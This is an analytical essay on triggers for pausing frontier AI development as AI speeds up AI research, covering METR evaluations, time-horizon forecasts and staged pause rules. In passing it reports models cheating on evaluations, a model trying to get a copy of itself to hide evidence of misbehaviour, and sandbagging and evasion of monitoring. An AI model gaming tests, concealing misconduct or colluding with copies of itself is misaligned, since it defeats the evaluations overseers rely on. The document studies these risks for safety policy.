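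METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, follow the same pattern. METR had ten working days with the model, its scores on 212 benchmarks, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. It was still below expert level on two tests that require more judgement: an open-ended research report and a set of conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up the people working on them.

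METR had less evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the time-horizon test, which left no usable result. METR (2026) still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That estimate is sensible, but it is a weaker basis for ruling out that the model has reached the level, because a level trigger is supposed to catch a model that breaks the trend.

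### Halting at a two-month time horizon

The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a level that anyone could look up. OpenAI would halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, crosses two months. That threshold is based on the time a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, will accept, which is about two months. The critique describes the number as somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive, but insists on a concrete commitment made in advance.

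The main argument for testing whether a model can do a two-month project half the time is that OpenAI's level clause doesn't specify a benchmark or a method of assessment. A model that can pass this test can also do a good part of a junior researcher's job, regardless of whether the pace of progress has changed.

A two-month horizon needs a definition, though. METR measures horizons in working time, so two months is about 350 hours. Counting every calendar hour gives about 1,460, which is two doublings higher. At the doubling time the critique assumes, models would reach that figure seven months later.

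METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, and either figure is far beyond that. New tasks would be expensive. Having three professionals each complete ten two-month tasks would take five years of skilled work, before anyone tested a model on them.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows what could happen without them. When METR counted cheating as failure, the 95% interval was 5 to 40 hours, entirely below the line. When it discarded the runs with cheating, the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, so METR could not have told whether the model had crossed the line. A lower line of 40 hours would be easier to test, but even the interval that counts cheating as failure reaches it.

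Even if someone solves the measurement problem, two months could be too strict, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear goals. A model might complete very long ones and still be unable to find a research question worth writing a paper about.

The stronger objection is that two months is too high a threshold. A rule-out test needs a threshold below which serious acceleration is implausible, but a two-month project consists of many pieces that take a day or a week. A model that does those pieces well could speed up research a great deal if people join them together. Something like this may already have happened. METR thought in September that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't reliably automate projects of several weeks, yet in November it estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. If both judgements are right, a two-month trigger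 would not have warned of a doubling. It could still warn of a tripling, but nobody has shown that it would. A developer could reasonably halt when a model reaches the two-month level, but a model's falling short of that level should not reassure the developer about the pace of research.

### High scores without research ability

A model can do well on research tasks by cheating, without being good at research. In the language model training task, Mythos Preview moved the real computation outside the part the test timed. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check the top scores. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard software. For example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

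Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble the test. METR considered this a plausible explanation for part of Mythos 5.1's success at the training speedrun.

In a rule-out test, these errors cause false alarms, which are the less harmful kind of error. A company that corrects for them can make a dangerous model look safe. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which is reasonable for estimating what a model can do honestly, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. In a rule-out test, the company would be safer closing the loophole and running the task again, and counting the cheating run as a success until then.

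### Ability that the test misses

A model may also be more capable than its score suggests. On the code-speed task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The first result fell just short of the threshold Anthropic equated with eight hours of human work, while the second passed the 40-hour threshold. Anthropic also discovered that a bug had limited models to a context of 200,000 tokens, although some could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and did not change its earlier decisions.

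This is why Davidson wants the model to have the best available scaffolds and tools. But the test can only include those that exist on the day, and a better scaffold may appear a month later. The company can allow for this by setting the bar lower or by repeating the test whenever its tools improve.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no case of it. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught this, and said it could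 become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

Mowshowitz thinks deliberate sandbagging would probably be discovered over time, but that a model which doesn't try very hard is more difficult to catch. One check is to compare a model's test results with its everyday work. If it regularly solves problems for its users that it fails in the test, the test score is too low. CoBench may have an advantage here because its problems come from everyday work, so a model may be less likely to recognise them as a test.

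### A narrow skill outside the test

Even an accurate score may measure the wrong skills. Anthropic doubts that a narrow skill would dramatically accelerate progress, because so much talent and computing power already go into improving models. AI would need either very broad abilities or an extreme and consistently useful strength in a core area, which Anthropic expects its staff would notice.

A general measure of capability might miss a model that a more specific test would catch. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's reckoning, so a company that looked only at the index would have taken it for an ordinary step forward. On CoBench, however, Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and left out many general skills.

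Mythos 5.1's speedrun result could be another early case. METR described it as consistent with an above-trend rise in particular abilities that matter for AI R&D. It suspected that these abilities were not enough for drastic acceleration, because feedback in much real research is sparse and expensive. That argument depends on where the bottlenecks are, which can change. If a company found a cheap way to score more of its research automatically, a skill that was harmless in September could become the one that matters. The company would then need to revise its rule-out test even if the model had not changed.

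## Triggers based on forecasts of time remaining

A company can set a level trigger well below the dangerous level to leave itself a margin, but the faster AI progresses, the less time that margin gives it. A forecast trigger sets the margin in months instead, and the natural minimum is the time the company needs to prepare.

### The formula for a steady trend

If a measure of AI doubles at a steady pace, the time left is the number of doublings still to come multiplied by how long each one takes:

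$$\text{months left}=D\times\log_2\frac{T}{H}$$

D is the doubling time in months, T is the dangerous level and H is the current level. One possible value for T is a time horizon of two months, or about 350 working hours. This level was proposed for OpenAI because a good conference paper takes a researcher about that long. For H, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, or 40 hours. T is 8.75 times H, which is 3.1 doublings away.

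The same update gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, whereas the trend from 2019 to early 2025 was about seven. The doubling time may also shrink as AI speeds up research. If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time the last one took, and n doublings remain, then

$$\text{months left}=D\times\frac{1-q^{\,n}}{1-q}$$

The table starts from 20 November 2026, when METR published the update, and shows when a trigger would fire for a company that needs 12 months to prepare and for one that needs six.

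| Doubling time | Months left | Two-month horizon reached | Fires, 12 months needed | Fires, 6 months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months, steady | 11 | October 2027 | Already met | April 2027 |
| 3.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 10 | September 2027 | Already met | March 2027 |
| 3.5 months, each doubling 20% shorter | 9 | August 2027 | Already met | February 2027 |
| 7 months, steady | 22 | September 2028 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
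| 7 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 20 | July 2028 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| 7 months, each doubling 20% shorter | 18 | May 2028 | May 2027 | November 2027 |

Using the recent doubling time instead of the old one moves the firing date by 11 months. Allowing for shrinking doubling times moves it by only one to four months, because the target is so close. A target ten doublings away would take 35 months to reach at a steady 3.5 months per doubling, but only 16 months if each doubling took 20% less time than the one before.

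The formula can also be solved for the horizon at which the company must act. If the company needs 12 months, it must act at 107 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, and at 32 hours if it doubles every three and a half. So a forecast trigger works like a level trigger whose threshold drops when progress speeds up.

### Errors in the starting value

An error that changes all models' horizons by the same proportion shifts a forecast but doesn't affect a rate trigger. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace and eight at the old one. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the forecast date forward by one to two months at the recent pace.

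The problem was much worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon depends on how METR scores its cheating. Metavert lists three values for that horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, a two-month horizon is 17 months, eight months or about one month away, depending on which value is used.

The starting value depends even more on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam infers from models' scores on Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so a trigger tied to OpenAI's figure would fire about 18 months later than one tied to the benchmark-based horizon, even if the internal horizon doubled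 every 3.5 months. Naam argues that it has been growing more slowly than that.

METR's update gives some support to this view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

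But Naam's comparison contains hardly any data from Anthropic. If progress there has already doubled, as METR estimated, a trigger set at a two-month horizon on real work could fire far too late.

### Anthropic's scaling buffer

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed "observed or projected" acceleration to satisfy a rate clause. The company's first policy, from 2023, tied forecasting to the tests, which had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. At the growth rate Anthropic later estimated, 35-fold a year, that increase would take about six months, or about three months if progress doubled in speed.

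Anthropic later dropped the buffer because it could not confidently predict what a model with six times the effective compute would be able to do. Version 2.1 required only informal forecasts of how far better prompting and tools might improve a model's results, and of how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round of tests. A new round was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Anthropic described both forecasts as open research questions and hoped to improve them until "they can be relied upon for risk judgments".

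It was probably right to doubt its predictions, but it still needed them after removing the buffer. With a test at every fourfold increase, a model that only just passes one test could be more than three-quarters of the way, on a log scale, to a sixfold increase by the next. At 35-fold growth per year, it would reach the sixfold increase about six weeks later.

### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a nuclear weapon if it abandoned its commitments. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. A September 2026 proposal for an enforceable AI pause applies the same idea by setting the permitted capability low enough that a skilled, well-funded team breaking the rules would still need two to three years to reach a dangerous level. The proposal defines that level as fully autonomous self-improvement or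 the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

The proposal calls for two to three years in the hope of getting at least one, because the estimate could be badly wrong. The permitted level would also change. For example, if someone leaked a more efficient training method, the overseers could ban the most capable permitted models or lower the limit on how many chips anyone may hold.

Limits on chips matter because the proposal concerns how fast a rule-breaker could progress during a pause, rather than today's pace. Suppose the dangerous level is a two-month horizon. If a rule-breaker could double the horizon every 3.5 months, a two-year breakout time would cap permitted models at a horizon of about three hours, not far above the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR gives for GPT-5. If limits on chips stretched the doubling time to seven months, the cap would be about 32 hours. Today's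 best models exceed both caps, and the proposal suggests destroying the weights of some of them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons does not extend to measurement. Inspectors can estimate a breakout time from a country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. For AI, someone would have to forecast how fast a hidden team could make discoveries, with AI helping it more at each step. Under the proposal, the margin would be longer because of this nonlinearity, which seems sensible, but nobody has shown that three years is long enough.

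### How AI forecasts have fared

Most forecasts underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

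The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

The time horizon also grew faster than forecast. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The newsletter Understanding AI used a doubling time of six or seven months to project that AI would manage week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. METR's November update already put the best models' time horizon at a week. According to emptysqua.re, the trend in METR's original paper implied month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.5 months would reach a month in mid-2027.

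Todd's own forecasts had the same fault. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. A company choosing between doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months could easily make the same compromise.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median forecast was 62%, and the best model reached 82%. These results are encouraging for a trigger with a short minimum time remaining, although benchmark scores are easier to forecast than the arrival of a dangerous ability.

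Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 75%, progress projected to take two years takes 32 months, so a trigger based on the scenario would have fired early. It was still one of the more useful forecasts to follow, because missing self-accelerating progress is much worse than a false alarm.

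### When feedback breaks the trend

A steady-trend forecast relies on past doubling times, which are out of date once AI begins to speed up research. Suppose each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before and the next will take 3.5 months. The last three took about 6.8, 5.5 and 4.4 months, an average of 5.6. If a two-month horizon is three doublings away, a company that projects this average forward will expect to reach it in 17 months, when it will take about nine. A company that needs 12 months to prepare will think it can wait, although it is already about three months late.

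Past data are of little help in predicting this. An exponential curve fitted METR's time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling comes faster than the last. But AI was contributing little to research for most of that period, so the good fit is weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

The AI Futures Project built feedback into its forecasting model, but the model still missed the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's November assessment to mean that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group has several hypotheses about what went wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion.

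The group forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using AI. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029, a median about 28 months away. By 10 November all the forecasters thought it would probably come in 2027, less than 14 months away. A trigger set to fire when the forecast time remaining fell below two years would not have fired in August, but by November the forecast would have been at least ten months below that threshold.

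The new dates could also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and the central estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up, and that estimate had a wide range. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

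A forecast trigger also has to specify which event is being forecast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon fully automate AI R&D, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck later. A company that wants to be ready for the second event could reasonably base its trigger on the first, since it is easier to forecast and should come earlier.

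### What better forecasting can repair

A range is more useful than a single date. Combining the two doubling times with a 2.3-fold error in the starting value puts a two-month horizon between seven and 30 months away. A company that needs 12 months to prepare its safeguards could act on the early end, for example by setting the trigger to fire at a 10% chance that the danger will arrive before they are ready. This makes false alarms more likely, and it still fails if the range is too narrow. In August, a rule based on a 10% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November would not have fired, because the model's estimate was below 4%.

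Updating forecasts promptly limits how long a bad one is used. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 after METR revised its tasks and tested new models. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company that revised its forecast once a year could have kept using the old date until the following winter.

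But a forecast updated on every new result can overshoot. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was about 40 hours, near the 80th percentile of the January forecast. The tasks had changed and the year was not over, so this doesn't settle which forecast was better. Still, a company would do better to refit the whole trend after each new model, using a method fixed in advance, than to rely on the latest score.

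Refitting also doesn't help if the measure is unsuitable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. That measure tracks the danger more closely, but it has all the problems of measuring uplift.

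Independent forecasters have less reason than the company to choose the slower doubling time. They can also build their own models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. But independent forecasters often lack the best evidence. Anthropic told METR it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which would also have helped outsiders to forecast. Todd's finding that company leaders came closest may partly reflect what they can see inside their companies.

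Independent forecasters also disagree. Lifland and colleagues and Naam published within two weeks of each other in November. One forecast expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027, while the other publication called such forecasts badly misleading. A company could give several forecasters the same confidential data, have them submit their dates separately, and act on one of the earlier dates. Using the median date would give the company more time before it had to act, but since 2025 the median has usually been too late.

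## Combining the triggers and setting what each one does

Davidson proposed pairing his rate trigger with a test of research tasks. The doubling that the rate trigger detects is a useful warning only if some time passes before the dangerous tripling, so he added the test to catch a sudden acceleration. Under his proposal, a company would have to pause after either warning unless it already had strong safeguards.

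The rate trigger is also a backup in case the company sets the test wrongly, because the pace of progress can still reveal the mistake, though perhaps late.

### Three invented histories

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can triple the pace of progress, and safeguards take four months to put in place. An alarm is then timely only if it comes at least four months before AI reaches that level. The histories below measure progress by how many months it would have taken at the old pace.

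In the first history, the pace climbs steadily from normal to triple over 24 months. AI reaches the dangerous level at month 24, after the equivalent of 48 months of normal progress. In the second, AI's help makes almost no difference until AI is very capable, and then the pace jumps from normal to triple within three months and stays there. The third has no acceleration. Researchers make a single discovery worth nine months of normal progress, and the pace then returns to normal. After the discovery, AI is still 27 months of normal progress short of the dangerous level, and the history ends a year later.

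The table applies both of Davidson's rate rules. The level trigger fires when AI is 12 months' worth of progress short of the dangerous level. The forecast trigger fires when AI would reach that level within 12 months if the average pace of the past six months continued. In the last two rows, the company overestimates the distance to the dangerous level by 12 months' worth of progress. All the rows leave out measurement errors, gaps between measurements and any check on the cause.

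| Trigger | Gradual rise (danger at month 24) | Jump (danger at month 3) | Single gain (no acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate: three years' progress in 18 months | Month 21: late | Month 10.5: late | Does not fire |
| Rate: one year's progress in six months | Month 15: timely | Month 4.5: late | At once: false alarm |
| Level | Month 19.7: timely | Six months before the rise begins: timely | Does not fire |
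| Forecast | Month 14.9: timely | Six months before the rise begins: timely | At once: false alarm |
| Level, danger misjudged | Month 24: late | Month 3: late | Does not fire |
| Forecast, danger misjudged | Month 18.4: timely | Month 2: late | Does not fire |

In the gradual rise, the alarm has to come by month 20. The 18-month rule fires a month too late, and the level trigger fires only about a week early, so checking every two months could make it late as well. In the jump, the deadline falls a month before the pace begins to rise, so no rate trigger can meet it.

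The forecast trigger gives the earliest warning of the gradual rise, but the single discovery also sets it off. The discovery raises the average pace of the past six months to 2.5 times normal, which makes the dangerous level look 11 months away when it is 27. The alarm clears after six months, when the discovery drops out of the average. Checking the cause could prevent this false alarm and the one from the six-month rate rule.

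In the jump, every trigger fires late if the company misjudges the dangerous level by a year's worth of progress. Each still fires eventually in both accelerations, because the pace stays high for long enough. But a level test built around a skill that dangerous models don't need could miss both accelerations.

### Requiring either trigger or both

Suppose a company uses the six-month rate rule and the level trigger, and has judged the dangerous level correctly. If it pauses when either trigger fires, it gets timely alarms in both accelerations, but also a false alarm from the single gain. If it pauses only when both have fired, it avoids the false alarm, but the alarm in the gradual rise comes at month 19.7 instead of month 15, and the alarm in the jump comes six weeks after AI has become dangerous.

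Anthropic's policy treats the threshold as met if either the level clause or the rate clause is satisfied, but the rate clause requires both a doubling and a plausible link to AI. A second trigger helps only if it can fire in time without the first. The level clause requires AI that can replace the entire research staff, so in the jump scenario it would probably fire no earlier than the danger arises and would add little protection.

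The two triggers should also use different evidence. If a company calculates its rate and forecast triggers from the same capability index, one unusually strong model can set off both, so requiring both would filter out few false alarms. A test on research tasks and the company's own records of software progress would make a better pair.

### What the costs of error imply

A company could adopt a staged rule, under which either trigger starts an investigation and the company pauses only if the investigators confirm the danger.

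The next table compares this with the simpler rules, using invented figures. In a year when dangerous acceleration begins, the rate trigger has a 50% chance of giving a timely alarm and the level trigger 70%. In a quiet year, the rate trigger has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the level trigger 20%. The two triggers' errors are independent. Investigators finish in time and confirm 90% of real accelerations and 20% of false alarms.

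| Rule for pausing | Timely pause if acceleration begins | Needless pause in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Rate trigger alone | 50% | 10% |
| Level trigger alone | 70% | 20% |
| Either | 85% | 28% |
| Both | 35% | 2% |
| Either, then an investigation | 77% | 6% |

Let p be the chance that dangerous acceleration begins this year, d the chance of a timely pause if it does, and f the chance of a needless pause if it doesn't. If failing to pause in time costs M and a needless pause costs F, then

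$$\text{expected cost}=p(1-d)M+(1-p)fF$$

If p is 10%, requiring both triggers is best only when a missed acceleration is less than about 0.8 times as harmful as a needless pause. Pausing as soon as either trigger fires is best when a missed acceleration is more than about 24 times as harmful. Between those ratios, the staged rule is best, not counting the burden of the investigations. If p is only 1%, the staged rule is best when a missed acceleration is between about 9 and 260 times as harmful.

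In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) applies similar reasoning to the choice of thresholds, holding that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the benefits people lose through delay. He looked for capabilities with a nontrivial chance of causing a catastrophe that costs more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of causing one that costs more than $10 billion. The damage from self-accelerating progress is hard to estimate in dollars. Anterola and colleagues convert companies' cybersecurity thresholds into expected yearly harm, but for automated AI research they don't model the harm and look only for a break in the trend.

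The harm from a needless pause is also uncertain, but part of it is losing lead time over rivals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted development. An 11-week pause, the length of METR's investigation of Anthropic, would use up about a fifth of that time.

### The case for acting at a low level now

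People who believe a missed acceleration could be irreversible set M so high that they would accept almost any false alarm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for conservative limits because nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and overshooting it could be catastrophic. Waiting also makes later limits on chips less effective, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability.

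In the invented histories, a company has to set its level trigger 24 months' worth of progress below its estimate of the dangerous level to protect itself against misjudging that level by 12 months' worth. It then gets a timely alarm in both accelerations even if the estimate is wrong by that much. But if the estimate is right, the company has to act in the jump 21 months before the danger, although four months would have been enough. The single gain also causes a false alarm three months after the discovery.

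AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI reaches roughly the level it calls Automated Coder, at which a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI. In August, its members' median forecasts for when AI would reach that level ranged from 2027 to 2030. It warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous levels. Its members disagree about imposing strict limits today, but all of them favour trying moderate limits now, so that governments learn how to enforce them.

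This is a good argument for trials and for a level below Automated Coder. But if today's models have already passed the chosen level, choosing it amounts to a decision to slow down immediately, and its supporters should defend it as one.

### The case for waiting until progress speeds up

A company that waits for observed acceleration doesn't have to guess which level is dangerous, and it never has to stop if bottlenecks keep progress steady. In August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) still found only limited evidence that AI was speeding up progress. METR's November estimate strengthened that evidence, at least for Anthropic.

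An early pause may also waste time. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that preparation is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones and get more help from AI. A pause far below that level may not add any time to this period, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and capabilities can catch up quickly afterwards. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, companies could make a threefold jump on the day a six-month ban on larger training runs ended. If they were still catching up when AI neared the dangerous level, the pause would have shortened the most useful period for preparation.

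This objection applies mainly to short pauses that leave research running. felipecalerof would instead cap and tax the computing power companies use for R&D, which would also slow algorithmic progress. The essay accepts that a full pause could be right if harm would come suddenly or without good leading indicators. If a company has only a rate trigger, the jump meets both conditions, so the argument for waiting is weakest where acceleration would be most dangerous.

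### How agreed thresholds could allow a compromise

Fist and colleagues argue that people who disagree about slowing AI down could still agree on when to do so, because they expect different things from automation. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will double the pace of AI progress, and a worried researcher thinks there is a 60% chance. The sceptic can accept a burdensome response to a doubling because they think it will probably never be needed, while the researcher gets a commitment that they think will probably take effect.

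Sceptics have more reason to agree to a rate trigger than to a level trigger with a low threshold. Many of them expect AI to write almost all research code but think that computing power will still limit progress. They would expect the low threshold to be reached soon, so by agreeing to it they would give up about as much as by agreeing to slow down now.

The proposed response is mild enough to attract both camps. If AI crossed a threshold, the US government and companies would consider moving staff and computing power out of automated AI research and into safety work, protection against AI-enabled attacks, and wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues suggest thresholds such as a certain rate of improvement on benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, or AI discovering an efficient attack on widely used encryption. They don't think today's automation justifies this response, and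 they don't ask anyone to commit to a particular set of guidelines. They see planning ahead as the main benefit, because a government facing a crisis without a plan might resort to something like a ban on data centres.

But if both camps are only obliged to consider a response, most of their disagreement remains. Once the threshold was crossed, the sceptic would have a reason to dispute the measurement and then to argue against doing anything. The compromise would be stronger if both camps also agreed in advance on the measure and on a small automatic response.

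### Doubling as an early warning

In its August risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic calls the doubling threshold a "potential early warning" rather than evidence that the threat has arrived. The company is most worried about AI research that keeps accelerating until effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

How early the warning comes depends on the normal rate of growth. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold yearly gain as an example of that rate, while its 2024 estimate was a 35-fold gain.

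| Normal yearly growth | Growth at double the pace | Pace that gives a thousandfold year | Pace that gives a ten-billion-fold year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | 3.1 times normal | 10.5 times normal |
| 35-fold | About 1,200-fold | 1.9 times normal | 6.5 times normal |

If the baseline is ninefold growth, a doubled pace is still well below the range that worries Anthropic, but if it is 35-fold, a doubled pace is already within that range. Anthropic would need to publish its current baseline before anyone could tell which applies.

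The warning could be short even with the lower figure. In the faster example from Chan and colleagues, the pace doubles after nine and a half months. If overall progress followed that example, a company that waited to see two years' progress in one year would have just under three months before its first thousandfold year. Anthropic's policy also lets it act when it expects a doubling, which could give it more time.

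If a doubling is only a warning, it makes sense to respond by preparing, not necessarily by halting. But Anthropic plans to have its main safeguards ready by the time its models reach the threshold, so it needs an even earlier warning to know when that work has become urgent. Anthropic says in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible, but it has not added any for AI R&D. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in August but was not slowing development broadly.

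### What each trigger should set in motion

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a staged rule from the policy of Magic, a company that develops AI for coding. If Magic's models exceed set scores on certain benchmarks, the company must begin testing them for dangerous capabilities. If it has not developed adequate tests by then, it must halt further model development until they are ready. This default is useful because a company can't avoid the next stage by failing to prepare for it. The later stages are vaguer, and the paper criticises Magic for not stating which capability level would require a pause or what would count as sufficient protection.

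The same approach can combine all three kinds of trigger. In the table below, an early sign of acceleration starts an investigation, a level trigger restricts the use of new models, and only stronger evidence leads to a pause.

| What fires | Response | Gradual rise | Jump | Single gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast below 12 months, or 1.5 times the normal pace over six months | Outside investigation; work on safeguards begins | Month 9 | Six months before the rise | At once |
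| Level trigger | New models stay out of AI research until safeguards are ready | Month 19.7 | Six months before the rise | Never |
| Three years' progress in 18 months, or investigators confirm an AI-caused doubling | Pause in development until safeguards are ready | Month 21, or earlier if investigators confirm it | Not needed if the restriction works | Never, unless investigators are mistaken |

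In the gradual rise, an investigation as long as METR's would finish in month 12, leaving eight months before the deadline for safeguards. In the jump, the restriction comes early enough to keep the dangerous models out of research. In the single gain, the company has to investigate but doesn't have to pause. But if the company misjudges the dangerous level, the restriction in the jump comes at month 3, which is too late. The level trigger should therefore have a generous margin, and its response should be one the company can tolerate for a long time.

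AI Futures Project suggests a restriction of this kind, under which companies' AI research could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It would slow progress most if AI were about to speed up research dramatically, and very little if sceptics of such a speed-up were right. For a more selective pause, Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres, while guarding against abuse of that power.

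Whether a company pauses before or after investigating should depend on how much warning time remains. After a doubling, pausing first, as Davidson proposes, keeps that time from running out during the investigation. An alarm at 1.5 times the normal pace comes earlier and is more often false, so the company can reasonably keep working while investigators look for the cause. It should still set a deadline and pause temporarily if the investigation isn't finished by then. felipecalerof suggests a similar automatic circuit-breaker because central decisions may be too slow.

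A pause also needs a condition for ending it. Davidson would let development continue once the company has three main safeguards:

- Security strong enough to stop both a well-resourced state and the company's own best AI systems.
- Controls and monitoring that prevent misaligned AI from corrupting the development of its successors.
- A responsible outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

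He also suggests, with less confidence, that the company use more than twice as much computing power to run AI on alignment research as on improving capabilities. Another of his lower-priority proposals would limit how fast the company may advance, unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, each company could invoke that exception against the other.

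Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, companies will rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. He would rather they honour it, even if they lose something by it, and demand much stronger reasons for changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it. A staged rule makes thresholds easier to honour, because a company that doubts an early alarm only has to accept an investigation rather than give up its next model.

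## Checking a company's finding that no trigger has been met

A company normally decides for itself whether it has met its own trigger. It reports the result in a system card or a risk report, and the result is usually that it has not. An outside reviewer who wants to test such a finding can work through six questions:

1. Which clause was in force on the date of the finding, and what baseline does it use?
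2. What evidence does the company give for each condition in the clause?
3. What result would have made the company say that it had met the trigger?
4. How old is the evidence?
5. Does the company have stronger models that it has not released?
6. Who made the decision, and who could change what the reviewer wrote?

Anthropic's first two risk reports are good test cases, because METR reviewed both and saw private material from the company each time.

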